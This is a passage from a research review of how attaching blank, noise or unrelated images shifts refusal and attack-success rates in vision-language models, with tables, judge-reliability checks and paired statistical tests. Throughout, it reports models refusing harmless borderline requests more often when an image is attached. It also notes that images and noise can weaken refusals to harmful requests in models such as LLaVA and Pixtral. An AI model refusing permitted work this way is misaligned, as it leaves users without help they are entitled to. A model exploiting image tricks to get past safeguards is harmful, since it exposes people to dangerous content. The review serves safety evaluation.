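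The three Qwen models come from successive generations, and only the newest shows a clear increase in refusals. This doesn't establish that safety training caused the increase, because each release also changed the image encoder and the training data, and Qwen2-VL-7B already refused so many borderline requests that its refusal rate had less room to rise. Zhang and colleagues also tried grouping models by how thoroughly their developers had trained them for safety. Four of the five models in their scan were in the same group, but the increases among those four ranged from 0 to 32 points.

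### A separate test of ten models

The 2026 study by Li and colleagues provides independent evidence, though only for open-weight models. Its benchmark, VISAFE-EVAL, covers the combinations of eight image conditions and three types of query described earlier. The blank was a white square, and the photographs were random choices from COCO, so they were unrelated to the requests. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was a refusal. The first five columns of figures give results for directly harmful queries, and the last gives refusals of safe questions without an image and with the blank:

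| Model | Text-only | Blank | Noise | Unrelated photo | Attachment effect (blank) | Safe questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 90.7% | 85.2% | 84.5% | 90.9% | −5.5 | 3.5% → 4.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 85.6% | 95.6% | 97.1% | 99.3% | +10.0 | 6.1% → 15.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 97.0% | 98.5% | 99.2% | 99.8% | +1.5 | 2.0% → 5.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 97.8% | 97.0% | 98.1% | 99.2% | −0.8 | 1.1% → 0.9% |
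| Qwen3.5-9B | 99.6% | 98.3% | 98.5% | 98.9% | −1.3 | 2.4% → 3.1% |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 98.5% | 98.3% | 98.3% | 98.5% | −0.2 | 2.7% → 3.1% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 92.3% | 91.2% | 90.1% | 94.2% | −1.1 | 3.0% → 3.3% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 90.9% | 90.9% | 92.5% | 92.7% | 0.0 | 2.4% → 4.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 94.5% | 98.2% | 98.9% | 99.5% | +3.7 | 1.8% → 4.9% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 79.2% | 71.8% | 73.9% | 77.3% | −7.4 | 0.9% → 0.9% |

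Five models refused at least 94.5 per cent of the harmful queries in all eight image conditions: Qwen3-VL-8B and 32B, both versions of Qwen3.5-9B, and Gemma-4-31B. The lowest rate was for Gemma without an image.

Qwen3-VL-2B refused more with every kind of image. Its refusal rate was 85.6 per cent for text alone and between 88.1 and 99.3 per cent with an image. The increase was smallest for pictures of the harmful request in standard type. Qwen2.5-VL-7B and GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking refused less with a blank image, by 5.5 and 7.4 percentage points respectively. These decreases are a little over two and a half standard errors if the conditions are treated as independent samples, so they are probably real, but they are much smaller than the changes in LLaVA and Pixtral.

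Li and colleagues kept only the harmful aims that at least eight of the ten models refused as plain text, which reduced 992 candidates to 472. This selection raises the text-only refusal rates, so an image can't increase them much further. It also makes small decreases more likely, because a model would answer some requests that it only just refused as text under any new condition. The increases in Qwen3-VL-2B and Gemma are more convincing because they occurred despite this selection.

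Li and colleagues conclude that the effects of different images do not rank in the same order across models. That is true of the table as a whole, but the unrelated photograph produced at least slightly more refusals than both the blank and the noise in all ten models. The models are related and received the same queries, so the ten results are not independent. Still, the pattern suggests that a test using only blanks would underestimate how often these models refuse when given real photographs.

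The photographs also raised the refusal rate on safe questions, to 37.1 per cent in Qwen3-VL-2B and 17.7 per cent in Qwen3-VL-8B. Some of these refusals could be answers pointing out that the picture was unrelated to the question, which a judge might count as refusing.

Both research groups tested Qwen3-VL-8B, and their results agree closely. With a blank image, its refusals of ordinary harmless requests rose from 2 to 5 per cent in one study and from 2.0 to 5.3 per cent in the other, and neither found much change on harmful requests. But Zhang and colleagues also found one of their larger effects in this model on borderline requests, which VISAFE-EVAL doesn't include. On VISAFE-EVAL's figures alone, a blank image seems to make little difference to Qwen3-VL-8B. Some of the other models that change little in the table could have a similar effect that the benchmark can't detect.

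### Newer frontier models

The results for hosted models come from a single preprint, and the four commercial models in it are no longer the newest. A search of preprints found no blank-image test of a more recent frontier model. Developers' system cards, the safety reports published with new models, could contain one. Gupta and Tanwisuth tested GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but they varied the system prompt and attached no images.

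The closest substitute for a blank-image test is *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), which compares text-only prompts with prompts containing images in eight models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. It also finds that whether prompts with images draw more refusals depends on the model. They did overall, but GPT-5 refused text-only prompts more often. The images were part of the attacks, with harmful content in either the picture or the text, so the comparison does not separate the effect of attaching an image from the effect of the attack's content.

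### Is an attached image a reasonable sign of risk?

A model that becomes more cautious when it receives an image may be making a sensible inference. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that people could plausibly attach images more often in sensitive situations. If harmful requests came with images twice as often as harmless ones, an attached image would double the odds that a request was harmful. That might justify refusing a borderline request, but not a request for a cake recipe. A shift in the model's refusal threshold would produce the same pattern, so the pattern can't show whether the caution is justified. The researchers had no data on real users and don't claim that the inference is wrong.

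They reply that a sensible rule of this kind should react to whether an image is attached, not to which uninformative image it is. In some models, the increase in refusals also depended on the colour or size of the canvas, which is irrelevant to the request. They add that the same canvas makes other models less cautious, and that most of the increase remained after a system prompt told the model to disregard the image as a meaningless placeholder. With this instruction, Claude's increase fell only from 54 to 42 points. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused more even when a system prompt mentioned an attached file but there was no file.

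The variation with colour and size is the strongest part of this reply because it appears within a single model. But it doesn't apply to GPT-4o-mini, whose refusals rose by 25 to 33 points with all ten images tested. By the researchers' own test, this model behaves much as if it followed a consistent rule about attachments. The opposite results in LLaVA and Pixtral are weaker evidence, since one model's poor response to images doesn't make another model's caution unreasonable.

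A defender of this caution could also argue that models learn about risk from real photographs, so a useful rule might give erratic results on blank canvases, which users rarely send. Zhang and colleagues tested no natural photographs, so they can't rule this out. Their results show that several models' caution isn't a precise response to risk, but it could still be a crude version of a reasonable response.

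Even a justified inference can cost more than it is worth. The researchers calculate how many times worse a harmful answer must be than a needless refusal for the canvas to break even. If a share π of requests is harmful, the canvas prevents π·Δ_harmful harmful answers per request and adds (1 − π)·Δ_benign needless refusals, where each Δ is the size of the change it causes. The break-even factor is

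k = [(1 − π)/π] · (Δ_benign/Δ_harmful).

If 1 per cent of requests are harmful, k is about 280 for Claude, 380 for Flash-Lite and 670 for GPT-4o-mini.

These factors are too high for ordinary traffic, because they are calculated as if every harmless request were borderline. Claude refused no more neutral requests with the canvas than without it. If 5 per cent of harmless requests were borderline and the rest were neutral, its factor would fall from 280 to about 14. Many people would accept 14 needless refusals to prevent one seriously harmful answer. Zhang and colleagues did not measure the share of harmful or borderline requests, and they do not say whether the trade is worthwhile.

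## How should refusals be counted and compared between image conditions?

A scoring method that misclassifies answers can make an attached image appear to have an effect when it has none, or hide a real effect. Researchers can limit both errors by scoring what an answer provides, counting refusals separately from other safe answers, and comparing the same requests with and without the image.

### Keywords, judge models and people

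Keyword matching counts refusals by searching each answer for phrases such as "I cannot". The version in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models* (2026) searches for 30 phrases anywhere in the answer. It records a successful attack if it finds none of them, the answer has at least ten characters, and the answer doesn't begin with an error or a block from the provider. The method is free and always gives the same result. However, it misses refusals in unusual wording, and it counts a compliant answer as a refusal if the answer contains one of the phrases.

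A list of refusal phrases can undercount or overcount refusals, depending on which phrases it includes. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (2026), a study of biosecurity risks in language models, compared a 31-phrase list from HarmBench with human labels on 200 answers. The list missed 41 of the 94 refusals, mostly because the models had declined indirectly. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) used broader patterns that included ethical disclaimers and warnings about misuse. They labelled half of the answers as refusals, more than human annotators did.

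Most of the image experiments use a second language model as a judge. On the 200 biosecurity answers, GPT-4o agreed with the human labels 94 per cent of the time, against 77.5 per cent for the phrase list. Researchers usually also report Cohen's κ, which allows for agreement by luck:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ),

where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each side uses each label. A κ of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. GPT-4o scored 0.88 and the phrase list 0.54. The gap isn't always so wide. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), phrase matching reached 0.80 and WildGuard, a specialised classifier, reached 0.93, although this comparison left out answers on which the human annotators disagreed.

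Judge models are much less reliable on the strange answers that some attacks produce. *Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana, 2026) tested an attack that adds an optimised string of tokens to a request. Changing only the judge model, and not its instructions, moved the reported attack success between 6 and 88 per cent. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used 6,642 human labels to check four judges on answers to several attacks, and found them only slightly better than chance on average. That sample contained only answers that another judge had already marked as harmful, so it left out the plain refusals that judges recognise easily. Blank-image tests with plainly worded requests should be easier to score.

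Human labels are the usual standard, but people also disagree. Two experts gave the same label to 93.43 per cent of the answers they both reviewed for *GuidedBench* (2025). Labels also depend on the instructions annotators receive. The annotators for *SORRY-Bench* (2024) chose "compliance" only if an answer had substantial content that directly resolved the request. They labelled everything else, including nonsense, as "refusal".

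### Answers that warn and then comply

The methods differ most on answers that begin with a warning or a refusal and then give the harmful content anyway:

| Scoring method | "I can't help with that", then the instructions | "This is illegal and unethical", then the instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Search for standard refusal phrases | Refusal | Harmful |
| Search that also includes ethical warnings | Refusal | Refusal |
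| Judge model asked whether the answer provides the harmful content | Harmful, if the judge follows its instructions | Harmful, if the judge follows its instructions |
| Human labels on the scale in *A Coin Flip for Safety* | Harmful | Harmful |

The human scale runs from 1, an explicit refusal with an explanation, to 5, full compliance. Partial compliance with caveats scores 3 and compliance with reservations scores 4. Responses that score 3 or higher count as harmful, even if their instructions would fail in practice.

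These differences can make it look as though attaching an image changes whether a model refuses. In the phishing example, LLaVA-1.5-7B complied both with and without the image, but gave a legal warning only without it. A search that counts ethical warnings as refusals would probably record a refusal without the image and a harmful answer with it.

A phrase search can also hide an effect. With plainly worded HarmBench requests, the canvas lowered attack success against Qwen3-VL-8B by 10 points because the model stopped adding harmful content after an opening refusal. The search would probably count those ten answers as refusals in both conditions and show no change.

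A judge model can make similar mistakes. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) combined a phrase search with a small judge model to find refusals. Human annotators reviewed 500 of the responses labelled as refusals and found that 27.2 per cent contained a substantive answer. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, found that apologetic wording alone could shift judges' preferences by up to 98 per cent when they chose which source of answers was safer. This is a concern if an image changes how apologetic a model sounds, although the figure doesn't translate into an error rate for judging single answers.

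Davis and colleagues propose a method that depends less on tone. A language model is given only the answer and infers what request its content would satisfy, ignoring anything the answer only repeats or refuses. Another query produces five decoy requests that resemble the original but ask for something different. The judge then compares the reconstructed request with each decoy and decides which, if either, asks for the same thing as the original. The attack counts as successful if the reconstruction is chosen in most comparisons. This method reduced the spread between judges from 82 points to 12 for the optimised-string attack. It tends to underestimate attack success because some harmful answers are too incomplete for the model to reconstruct the request.

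### Safe answers that are not refusals

Liu and colleagues counted every safe answer as a refusal, which loses information. In one of their examples, the request asks how to use skis to hurt people on a slope. With one setting of their proposed defence, LLaVA-1.5-7B gives general advice about skiing responsibly. With a stronger setting, it says only "I am not sure about something". Both answers are safe, but neither is a refusal, and the researchers present the second as a malfunction.

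Responses that are neither harmful answers nor explicit refusals can be given a third label. *TukaBench* (2026), a safety benchmark for African languages, calls them "deflected" answers, and they often suggest that the model didn't understand. *SpeechJBB* (2026) uses the same three labels for models that accept speech. In 360 comparisons, its judge and human annotators disagreed only 2 times over whether an answer was a refusal or harmful, but 39 times over whether it was a deflection or harmful.

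A model may deflect when it is shown a control image. For example, it might answer a harmful request paired with a white square by simply describing the square. This lowers the attack success rate, but the model hasn't become more willing to refuse. If a study reports only safe and unsafe answers, a model that was merely distracted by the image will look cautious. Reporting both the refusal rate and the attack success rate for the same answers would distinguish deflection from refusal.

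In their September 2026 preprint, Zhang and colleagues use one classifier for refusals of harmless requests and another for harmful answers to harmful requests. This avoids treating "safe" as "refused", but it also means that the drops in attack success they report do not directly measure more frequent refusal. They automatically count empty answers as refusals, which makes sense when a provider's filter has blocked the answer but could also count a technical failure as a refusal. They checked for this in Qwen3-VL-8B and found no empty answers.

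They also acknowledge that their two-way labels would miss a model that still answers but softens or reframes what it says. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) records whether the model complied, what reason it gave, and whether its refusal was explicit, implicit or apologetic. Its judge matched human labels with a κ of 0.857 for compliance and 0.860 for the reason, so the extra detail need not make scoring unreliable.

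### Comparing each request with itself

Because an image experiment sends the same requests in both conditions, researchers can compare each request with itself. For Pixtral-12B, the published results of Zhang and colleagues give this breakdown of 100 harmful requests:

| | Harmful answer with canvas | No harmful answer with canvas | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful answer without image | 44 | 4 | 48 |
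| No harmful answer without image | 37 | 15 | 52 |
| Total | 81 | 19 | 100 |

The attachment effect is (37 − 4)/100, or 33 percentage points. The exact McNemar test uses only the 41 requests whose outcome changed, because the other 59 give no information about the direction of the effect.

With no real effect, each change is like a coin toss, so the test asks how often 41 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 37 to 4:

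p = 2 · [C(41,0) + C(41,1) + C(41,2) + C(41,3) + C(41,4)] / 2⁴¹ ≈ 1.0 × 10⁻⁷,

where C(41,k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the 41 changes went in the rarer direction. The factor of 2 covers an equally uneven split in the opposite direction. A result like this would occur about once in ten million experiments if the canvas made no difference.

On harmful requests from OR-Bench, Qwen3-VL-8B's outcome changed only three times. One answer became harmful and two stopped being harmful. If each change were equally likely to go either way, three changes would always split at least as unevenly as 2 to 1, so p = 1. Even if all three had gone the same way, p would have been 0.25. Five changes in one direction give p = 0.063 and six give p = 0.031, so this test needs at least six changed outcomes to reach the usual threshold of 0.05.

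The size of the difference in refusal rates isn't enough to judge how strong the evidence is. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) illustrates McNemar's test with splits of 11 to 1 and 25 to 15. With 100 requests, both splits would give a 10-point difference, but the p-values are about 0.006 and 0.15. Readers can't tell these cases apart if a study reports only the two overall rates.

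Pairing also makes the test more sensitive. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which uses the paired test to compare Yiddish language models, explains that it controls for how difficult each item is. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's attack success fell from 11 to 5 per cent, the paired test gave p = 0.031. A standard test that treated the two conditions as unrelated groups of requests would give about 0.12.

Zhang and colleagues corrected 69 of these tests for false positives, since up to three or four could fall below 0.05 by chance even if the images had no effect. They chose how to group the tests only after collecting the data, which weakens the correction. However, 36 of the results, including the rises in attack success for Pixtral and LLaVA, also pass a stricter correction that doesn't depend on the grouping and requires p to be below about 0.0007.

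### When there is almost nothing to prevent

The three changes in Qwen3-VL-8B are uninformative for another reason. Without an image, the model gave harmful answers to only 2 of the 100 requests. Even if a canvas prevented both and caused no others, the 2 to 0 split would give p = 0.5. At a rate of 2 in 100, researchers would need about 300 requests to expect six harmful answers, and the canvas would have to prevent all six and cause none for the difference to be statistically significant. The 95 per cent interval for the model's 1-point decrease runs from −6.1 to +3.7 points, which rules out a large change but doesn't show that there is no effect.

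Researchers can still detect an increase in harm when a model's unsafe rate starts low. LLaVA-1.5-7B started at about 2 per cent on VLSafe, and a blank image raised its unsafe rate to 57 per cent. A low starting rate does make it hard to tell whether a blank image makes the model safer, because the rate has little room to fall.

Researchers can make a protective effect easier to detect by using requests that succeed more often. When Zhang and colleagues reworded requests to raise attack success on Qwen3-VL-8B, adding the canvas increased success for some wordings and reduced it for others. They had decided beforehand to treat a comparison as adequately powered only if attack success without an image was between 10 and 90 per cent. Within that range, success can rise or fall, but there may still be too few requests to detect a small effect.

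Low rates also distort κ. Two judges agreed on 97 to 98 per cent of Qwen3-VL-8B's answers to harmful requests, but their κ was only 0.49 to 0.56. Almost all the answers were safe, so chance alone would produce very high agreement, and a few disagreements had a large effect on κ.

### Variation between runs

When Zhang and colleagues ran Qwen3-VL-8B three times at temperature 0 without an image, it refused 51, 54 and 53 per cent of the same borderline requests. The model ran on the researchers' own server, so changes to a commercial service can't have caused the variation.

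A difference of 3 points is small compared with Qwen3-VL-8B's increase of about 30 points with the canvas, but it could account for much of a 5-point effect. Individual answers can also change while the overall rate stays the same. In one comparison, Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 37 per cent of borderline requests both with and without the canvas, although 14 of the 100 outcomes changed, seven in each direction. Random variation causes changes like these, but it should cause them equally in both directions, so they don't register as an effect in the McNemar test.

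This works only if nothing else differs between the conditions, which is why Zhang and colleagues reran three models with 200 requests, half of them with an image, shuffled into one batch. They compared each result with the original method using the same image file:

| Model | Increase in refusals, original method | Increase in refusals, shuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38 points | 42 points |
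| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 23 points | 23 points |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 22 points | 18 points |

The exact match for Flash-Lite is weaker evidence than it looks because the model returned identical answers to all 200 requests, so the check had no variation to detect. The other two models vary between runs, and their results make request timing an unlikely explanation for the effect.

The judge also adds some variation. When GPT-5-mini scored the same stored Pixtral answers again, it changed 2 of 100 verdicts, which moved the attachment effect from 33 to 35 points. The researchers reported the lower figure.

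### Whether the judge is equally accurate with and without an image

Zhang and colleagues argue that a judge that is always too strict will raise the rates in both conditions, leaving the difference between them intact. This is true if the judge adds the same number of points to each. But ordinary misclassification also shrinks the difference. If a method detects a share s of real refusals and wrongly flags a share f of other answers, then

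measured change = (s − f) × true change,

as long as s and f are the same in both conditions. The phrase list in *A Blind Spot in Alignment* detected 56.4 per cent of refusals and wrongly flagged 3.8 per cent of other answers. With those error rates, it would report a true increase of 50 points as about 26.

A more serious problem arises if the judge's accuracy differs between conditions, because the refusal rate could then appear to change when the model's behaviour hasn't. High overall agreement with human raters doesn't rule this out. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), a judge agreed with human raters on 94.8 per cent of 97 answers (κ = 0.90), but in one control condition its labels gave an attack success rate of 32.3 per cent, far above the human raters' figure.

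Zhang and colleagues therefore had other models score the stored answers. GPT-5-nano preserved every significant result in the main comparisons except one for Gemini 2.5 Flash that was already doubtful. Because it comes from the same company as GPT-5-mini, it may share the same errors, so the researchers also used Gemini 2.5 Pro on 2,200 answers that mattered most to their argument. The two judges gave the same verdict on 94.4 per cent of them:

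| Attachment effect | GPT-5-mini | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Benign refusal, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +52.3 | +57.0 |
| Benign refusal, GPT-4o-mini | +36.3 | +34.0 |
| Benign refusal, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | +34.7 | +34.7 |
| Attack success, Pixtral-12B | +33 | +30 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro counted 2 to 12 points more refusals in every benign condition, but the differences between conditions changed by less than 5 points. The preprint's records list GPT-5-mini as the only judge for the 39-point rise in LLaVA-1.5-7B, so that figure lacks the same check, although other studies found rises in LLaVA with different judges. Absolute rates are much less reliable. The researchers report that judges can differ by a factor of two to four in the attack success they assign to the same answers, mainly because they disagree about partly completed code.

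Two judge models can make the same mistake, so the researchers also labelled 100 answers for refusal and 100 for harm without seeing the judge's verdicts. GPT-5-mini's agreement with these labels was κ = 0.79 for refusal and 0.68 for harm. The harm sample included 32 answers from Pixtral, so the result for that model has some direct support.

The refusal sample was split almost evenly between text-only and image requests. The judge's refusal rate was 4.1 points higher than the human labels gave for text-only requests and 7.8 points higher for requests with an image. This suggests that the judge could exaggerate the effect of attaching an image on the refusal rate by about 3.8 points (calculated before rounding), but the 95 per cent interval runs from −8.3 to +15.9. The answers came from an earlier study in which the images carried attack content, so the judge's bias may differ with blank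 canvases. Zhang and colleagues give no equivalent estimate for the harm judge.

A true bias at the top of that interval would reduce the first borderline results from 51 to about 35 points for Claude, from 34 to 18 for GPT-4o-mini, and from 23 to 7 for Flash-Lite. All three models would still refuse more with the canvas, but Flash-Lite's increase would be small. A bias of that size could explain all of the 7-point increase in InternVL3-8B and the 9-point increase in Gemma-3-12B. Labelling several hundred blank-canvas answers by hand, with equal numbers from each condition, would narrow the interval considerably.

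## Is a blank or noise image a neutral control?

In many models, a blank or noise image is not a neutral control. A blank image contains no information about the request, but its colour or size can still change how often a model refuses. In the September 2026 preprint by Zhang and colleagues, one hosted model refused 22 more harmless requests per hundred when the canvas was black instead of white. An attachment effect measured with one control image may therefore differ from the effect measured with another, equally meaningless image.

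### What agreement between controls would show

A blank or noise image could change a model's behaviour because it is unfamiliar, which an ordinary photograph would not do. The control would then add more than the presence of an image, contrary to what the tester assumes. Vision-language models learn mostly from pictures with something in them, and few people attach an empty square to a question. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar colours in a photograph, but they are identical in a blank and unrelated in noise. A blank is probably more familiar to a model trained on scanned documents, which has seen many images that are mostly white.

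The changes from the text-only condition can be written as

blank = A + U₁, noise = A + U₂, unrelated photograph = A + C,

where A is the effect of attaching any image, U₁ and U₂ are the effects of each image's unfamiliarity, and C is the effect of what the photograph shows. There are three measurements and four unknowns, so a tester can't solve for A. The pattern of results is still informative.

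If all three images have about the same effect, the simplest explanation is that A accounts for nearly all of that effect. LLaVA-1.5-7B comes close to this on VLSafe, where its unsafe rate was between 57 and 62 per cent with blank, noise and harmless photographic images. Unfamiliarity can't be the main reason for those unsafe answers, because ordinary photographs produced at least as many.

If the blank and noise images produce different results, at least one of them has an effect of its own. If their results match but differ from the photograph's, the two unusual images may share an effect that the photograph lacks, or the photograph's content may explain the difference.

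The ten models that Li and colleagues tested in 2026 fit this ambiguous pattern. On directly harmful queries, they refused at similar rates with a blank or noise image, and more often with an unrelated photograph. A tester who attached only a blank image to Qwen2.5-VL-7B would report that an image weakened refusal, and adding a noise image would seem to confirm it, but the loss disappears with photographs. In GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking, photographs shrink the loss from 7.4 points to 1.9. These differences are small, and the photographs may have prompted some caution that offset a real effect of attaching an image. Still, they show why a second meaningless image is a weak check on the first.

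### Comparing images with each other

Zhang and colleagues tested neutrality more directly by comparing two images with each other. Both conditions had an image attached, and the researchers changed one property of it at a time. The requests were 100 borderline ones, so the figures are changes in benign refusal:

| Comparison | Model | Change in refusals | Requests newly refused / no longer refused | 95% interval |
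|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black canvas against white, 512 × 512 pixels | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | +22 | 22 / 0 | +13.7 to +29.7 |
| Caption image against blank, 1024 × 141 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | +30 | 31 / 1 | +20.2 to +38.7 |
| Caption image against blank, 1024 × 141 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +28 | 30 / 2 | +18.0 to +37.0 |
| Caption image against blank, 1024 × 141 | GPT-4o-mini | +1 | 5 / 4 | −4.8 to +6.8 |
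| Blank of 1536 × 1536 against 256 × 256 | Qwen3-VL-8B | +16 | 18 / 2 | +7.7 to +24.9 |

The caption image is a white strip with a typed sentence describing a mountain landscape, so its content is unrelated to the requests.

Flash-Lite's response to colour is the clearest sign that a blank image isn't neutral. Compared with the text-only condition, its refusals rose by 23 points with a blank white square, 36 with a grey one and 45 with a black one, although the colour of the square has no bearing on how dangerous a question about shoplifting is.

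The choice of blank also changes the content effect. Against a white strip of the same size, the caption image adds 30 points to Flash-Lite's refusals. Against the black square, it would add only 12. (The shapes differ, but shape made little difference to this model: turning the white strip on its side changed the result by 1 point.)

Flash-Lite's refusals rose by 23 to 57 points, depending on which of the ten test images it received. Claude's rose by 32 to 60 points over the three images it received. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed no significant change with any of the ten.

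In Claude and Flash-Lite, images with something in them raised refusals much more than a blank did, which suggests that the blank's effect was not mainly due to its odd emptiness. A blank therefore probably understates how much an ordinary picture would raise refusals in these two models, although Zhang and colleagues tested no photographs.

Gemma-3-12B may respond in the opposite way. On a commercial host, it refused 6 per cent of the requests without an image, 13 per cent with a blank strip and 6 per cent with the caption image. On the researchers' own server, the figures were 5, 12 and 9 per cent. These differences come from only a few requests, but they suggest that part of Gemma's small increase is specific to empty images. A tester therefore can't assume that a blank image always biases the results in the same direction.

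### Repeats with separately made images

One caption or drawing could have some peculiarity that affects refusal. Typed text is a particular concern because some attacks put the harmful request into a picture as text, and developers may have trained models to be wary of it. Zhang and colleagues therefore made three line drawings, which had no writing in them, and three caption images with different sentences. They compared each with a blank of the same size, collecting all the answers in one run:

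| Model | Type of image | Refused with blank | Refused with each of the three images | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Drawing | 47% | 71%, 67%, 74% | +23.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Caption | 50% | 76%, 73%, 70% | +23.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Drawing | 34% | 59%, 63%, 54% | +24.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Caption | 38% | 62%, 71%, 57% | +24.7 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Drawing | 46% | 37%, 38%, 39% | −8.0 |
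| GPT-4o-mini | Caption | 43% | 43%, 43%, 46% | +1.0 |

All twelve images in the Claude and Flash-Lite rows led to significantly more refusals than the blank image (p < 0.001 for each). The drawings had about the same effect as the captions, so typed text alone can't explain the increase.

GPT-4o-mini refused less often with the drawings than with the blank, and two of the three differences were significant. Zhang and colleagues describe this model as unaffected by the properties of an image, which was true of their first ten images but is slightly too strong here. Without an image, the model refused 13 per cent of the time in the earlier run. Against that baseline, the drawings raised the refusal rate by roughly a quarter less than the blank did.

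Claude's caption effect fell from 28 points in the first test to 23 in the repeat, largely because Claude refused 43 per cent of requests with the blank strip in one run and 50 per cent in the other. Differences of a few points between separate runs of Claude therefore mean little.

A blank control needs to be the same size as the image it is compared with. With both at 512 by 512 pixels, line drawings raised Claude's refusal rate by 24 points over a blank. In an earlier test, the blank was 1024 by 768 and the drawing was 1189 by 1418. Claude refused 64 per cent of requests with that blank and 58 per cent with the drawing, which suggests that drawn content makes no difference. Claude's refusal rate with a blank was also 14 to 17 points lower at 512 by 512 than at the larger size. The discrepancy between the tests is too large to be ordinary variation, though size may not explain all of it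 because the tests ran separately.

The researchers couldn't repeat the colour comparison with separately made files, because two plain black squares of the same size are identical. The lack of repeats is less of a weakness here, since there is only one such image to test. Testing more shades would show whether refusals rise steadily as the canvas darkens.

All these comparisons use harmless requests, mostly from the first borderline sample, which covered only deception and harassment. No one has tested whether a black canvas also prevents harmful answers more often than a white one does.

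### How much the size of a blank matters

For Qwen3-VL-8B, Zhang and colleagues combined four sizes of canvas with three colours. Without an image, the model refused 51 per cent of the borderline requests. The canvases raised this by:

| Colour | 256 × 256 | 512 × 512 | 1024 × 1024 | 1536 × 1536 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | +23 | +26 | +31 | +36 |
| Grey | +20 | +33 | +36 | +39 |
| Black | +23 | +26 | +33 | +35 |

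Refusals rose with canvas size for every colour. The largest canvas raised refusals by 12 to 19 points more than the smallest did, which agrees with the 16-point difference in the first comparison. Another run with white canvases gave a 13-point difference. At any one size, refusals differed by at most 7 points between colours.

Even the smallest canvas raised refusals by at least 20 points, so attaching an image seems to account for more than half of the effect, and the image's size for the rest. But two research groups could test the same model on the same requests, follow their protocols perfectly, and still get different results. If one used a small grey square and the other a big one, the first would report an attachment effect half as large as the other's.

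Qwen3-VL-8B turns larger images into more tokens, from 64 for the smallest canvas to 2,304 for the largest. Length alone doesn't seem to explain why larger images raise refusals, because text padding of similar length didn't. Zhang and colleagues leave open which property of the larger image is responsible.

Size made no such difference in two of the hosted models. Flash-Lite's refusals rose by 32, 23 and 24 points with white squares of 256, 512 and 1536 pixels a side, and GPT-4o-mini's rose by 32, 31 and 33. The researchers point out that many deployed systems convert every image to a fixed number of tokens, which may explain this. Qwen3-VL-8B responds to size but hardly to colour, while colour affects Flash-Lite and size has no consistent effect on it. Standardising only size or only colour would therefore make some models' results more comparable and leave others as variable as before.

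### What different strengths of noise add

A single test with pure noise has the same limitation as a single blank, because it gives one rate that combines the effect of attaching an image with any effect of the noise. The graded experiment by Wei and colleagues is more informative because it shows how the rate changes as the image becomes less noisy.

In one study, researchers covered pictures illustrating the HADES requests with noise at four strengths, from 100 down to 25 per cent, and kept the full request in the text. LLaVA-1.5-7B gave more harmful answers as the noise weakened and the picture became easier to see. By the researchers' measure, images with weaker noise also shifted the model's internal state further towards complying.

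Pure noise produced the fewest harmful answers in the series, which suggests that the strangeness of noise was not the main thing weakening LLaVA's refusals. Noise is therefore a conservative stand-in for a harmful picture in this model, but this doesn't make it neutral. The series had no text-only condition, so it can't show how much pure noise weakened refusals.

Each reduction in noise made the harmful subject more visible and also made the image look more like an ordinary picture. Either change could have raised the rate of harmful answers. Repeating the series with harmless pictures would separate the two effects. If harmful answers still increased as the noise weakened, the image's ordinary appearance would be at least partly responsible.

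*Safeguarding Vision-Language Models* (2025) comes closest to that experiment. Its researchers added noise to a harmless picture and measured how often models produced toxic text. The noise was fairly mild: at the lowest level in the table, a typical pixel changed by about 12 per cent of the full brightness range. The table gives the percentage of attacks that the researchers counted as successful:

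| Model | Clear picture | Noise 30/255 | Noise 50/255 | Noise 70/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-Vision-11B | 45.4 | 46.4 | 47.6 | 48.5 |
| Ivy-VLM-3B | 29.9 | 35.5 | 40.3 | 42.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 36.8 | 39.3 | 39.5 | 46.1 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 43.9 | 51.5 | 52.8 | 54.0 |

Noise raised the rate in all four models, by between 3 and 12 percentage points at the highest noise level, but more noise didn't always raise it further. In MiniGPT-4, the rate rose from 34.8 per cent with a clear picture to 46.3 per cent at a noise level of 50/255, then fell to 44.1 per cent at 75/255.

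These figures measure how toxic the output is, not whether the model refuses. The prompts come from RealToxicityPrompts, a set of text openings that tend to lead to offensive continuations, and an automatic service, Perspective API, scores the output for qualities such as profanity, threats and sexually explicit language. A polite guide to phishing would score as harmless, although a refusal test would count it as a serious failure. A model that continues a vulgar sentence would score badly even if the request was not one it should refuse. Every condition also included an image, so the study can't show the effect of attaching one.

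Even so, it helps with the problem in Wei and colleagues' experiment. Mild noise on a harmless picture raised LLaVA-1.5-7B's rate of toxic output from 57.7 to 60.1 per cent, whereas noise on harmful pictures lowered its rate of harmful answers. The noise itself doesn't seem to make LLaVA more careful. It more likely hid the harmful subject, but the two measures are so different that comparing them is only suggestive.

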